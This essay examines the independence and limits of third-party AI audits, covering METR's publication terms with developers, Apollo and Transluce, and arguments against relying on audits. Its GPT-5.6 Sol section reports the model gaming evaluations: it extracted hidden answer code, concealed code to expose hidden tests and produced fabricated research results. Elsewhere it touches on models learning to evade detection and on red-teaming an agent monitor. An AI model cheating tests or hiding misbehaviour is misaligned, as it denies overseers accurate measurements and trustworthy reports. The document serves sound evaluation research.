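METR negotiated better terms for the Frontier Risk Report of 2026. The participating companies could not veto the public report, but they could withhold their own non-public information, and they saw a draft a week before publication. Any company could also leave silently before approving the release of its information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its judgment, for example about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

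Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because customers and investors need them to reward safer companies, which is one of the main reasons for publishing audits. If companies with bad results are also more likely to leave quietly, the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

The table compares these terms with those of other recent assessments.

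| Assessment | Company's control over publication | What readers can learn about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | OpenAI must approve the report | METR describes the approval and OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) | No veto, but companies can redact their own information or leave silently | METR notes redactions only if it considers them highly relevant to its conclusions |
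| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen models (2025) | None | METR marks the reports "no company involvement" |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from late 2026) | Only agreed claims, models and periods are in scope | Apollo may explain the conditions of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | No public results on internal-only models | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused |

Evaluators have the most freedom to publish when they need nothing from the developer. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 reports through November 2025, eight of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could publish those three without permission, but it had no inside information about how the companies had trained or tested the models.

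Apollo Research has often published its results through developers. Its *Scheming research* lists its contributions to developers' system cards, including tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. The developer controls the system card, so readers depend on the developer to present Apollo's findings fairly. In January 2026, Apollo became an investor-backed company and began to develop tools for monitoring AI agents, which it intends to sell first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Some of the developers it assesses could therefore become its customers, which changes its incentives. Apollo reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. In September, it published principles for embedded evaluations that call for publicly reported assessments.

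Keeping some audit details secret protects the public. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising a proposal by its Canadian counterpart, describes a policy of maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of hazardous material. An evaluator would withhold working jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons, since criminals could use them and developers might train on them. But these risks don't justify hiding that a model's safeguards failed or that a developer refused access.

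Evaluators can also publish what they had to take on trust. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, such as that nobody had deliberately suppressed the model's abilities. The report's timeline shows that on 12 November OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. These details help readers judge how much weight the results deserve.

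### GPT-5.6 Sol: a finding that did not delay a release

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not reliably measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR both the final model and a version with fewer restrictions, along with the raw reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

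The model cheated repeatedly, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it concealed code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
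|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so an important part of the independent assessment depended on the company's own evidence.

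METR did not advise against release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and promoted its record score on a test of long professional tasks. According to R&D World, OpenAI's own system card also mentioned the cheating, along with fabricated research results. The outside finding of cheating was public and consistent with the company's own evidence, but there is no sign that it changed the launch.

This does not show that OpenAI ignored a warning, because METR gave it no reason to wait. But nobody had decided beforehand what should happen if a test was inconclusive. A financial auditor who cannot gather enough evidence must decline to give an opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept a listed company's annual accounts on that basis. No similar rule stops an AI developer from releasing a model that cannot be measured, and in practice the inconclusive result had the same effect as a pass. A rule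 could require developers to assume the higher estimate until there is a better test. That would delay some harmless models, but it would give developers a reason to stop their models from cheating.

METR was reassured that the bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether this has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

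Findings about internal systems can be easier to act on. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A developer can fix a specific weakness and ask the same people to attack the system again, but it is much less clear how it should respond to an estimate that might be 11 hours or 270 hours.

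### The case against relying on audits

Both central proposals warn against expecting too much from audits. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to bring accountability, and criticise what they call a "magic incantation" of audits. Anderljung and colleagues fear that badly designed scrutiny could create a false sense of security.

Audits can be worse than none if they miss many dangerous models and lead customers to trust the models that pass too much. Suppose that 10 in every 100 models are dangerous and audits catch three. If customers then give the models that passed 50% more sensitive work, the seven dangerous ones that remain will do as much harm as 10.5 would have done without audits. If audits caught five, the harm would fall to that of 7.5 models, even with the extra use.

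In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing through British public life, the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly that many audits check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that they reassure people more reliably than they inform them. Some organisations keep the paperwork for auditors separate from their real activities. Others change what they do so that auditors can measure it more easily.

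An AI developer might have a well-documented safety committee that never delays a launch, or it might move researchers from open-ended study of its models to tests that produce neat figures for an auditor. Power was not writing about AI, and his argument is an interpretation of many institutions, not a measurement of how often audits fail. Still, it is a good reason to ask what a developer did differently because of an audit.

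In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Raji and others examined audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, campaign groups and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An audit's effects are hard to measure, since it may influence a law years later and companies rarely admit why they changed a product. But the result counts against the assumption that a sound finding will lead to a remedy by itself.

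Mandatory audits can also have little effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly built system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites as an example New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

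Redwood Research raises a more technical objection to reports that conclude a frontier model is safe partly because existing methods would probably have revealed a dangerous ability or tendency. It argues that current tests do not strongly support such claims, and its examples include METR's Frontier Risk Report. If Redwood is right, even an honest auditor with good access may be too confident.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They rely on assurance levels, audit conclusions that expire and an auditor of auditors to prevent this. They also argue that publishing more information is no substitute for auditing, because many of the relevant details have to stay confidential and only experts can interpret them. This is a strong argument for some kind of outside inspection, but it does not show that private auditors are better placed to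 do it than a public agency.

There is also evidence that outside findings can have large effects. Raji and colleagues say third parties contributed to successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and the withdrawal or redesign of products. These successes were picked from a larger number of investigations, so they are compatible with what Birhane and colleagues found. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that audits can change conduct, though the regulator there was already willing to punish the worst polluters.

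METR defends its limited arrangements as practice for formal oversight. It thinks evaluators should work out how to assess models before they take on the friction that oversight adds. That is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake the practice for oversight, so METR's warnings about its own independence are valuable.

Audits cannot settle some questions about AI. An auditor can establish whether a face recognition product works equally well on everyone, but a legislature has to decide whether the police may use it. According to Stanford HAI, Raji told a workshop in 2024 that people should recognise the limits of audits and that certain uses of AI should be banned altogether.
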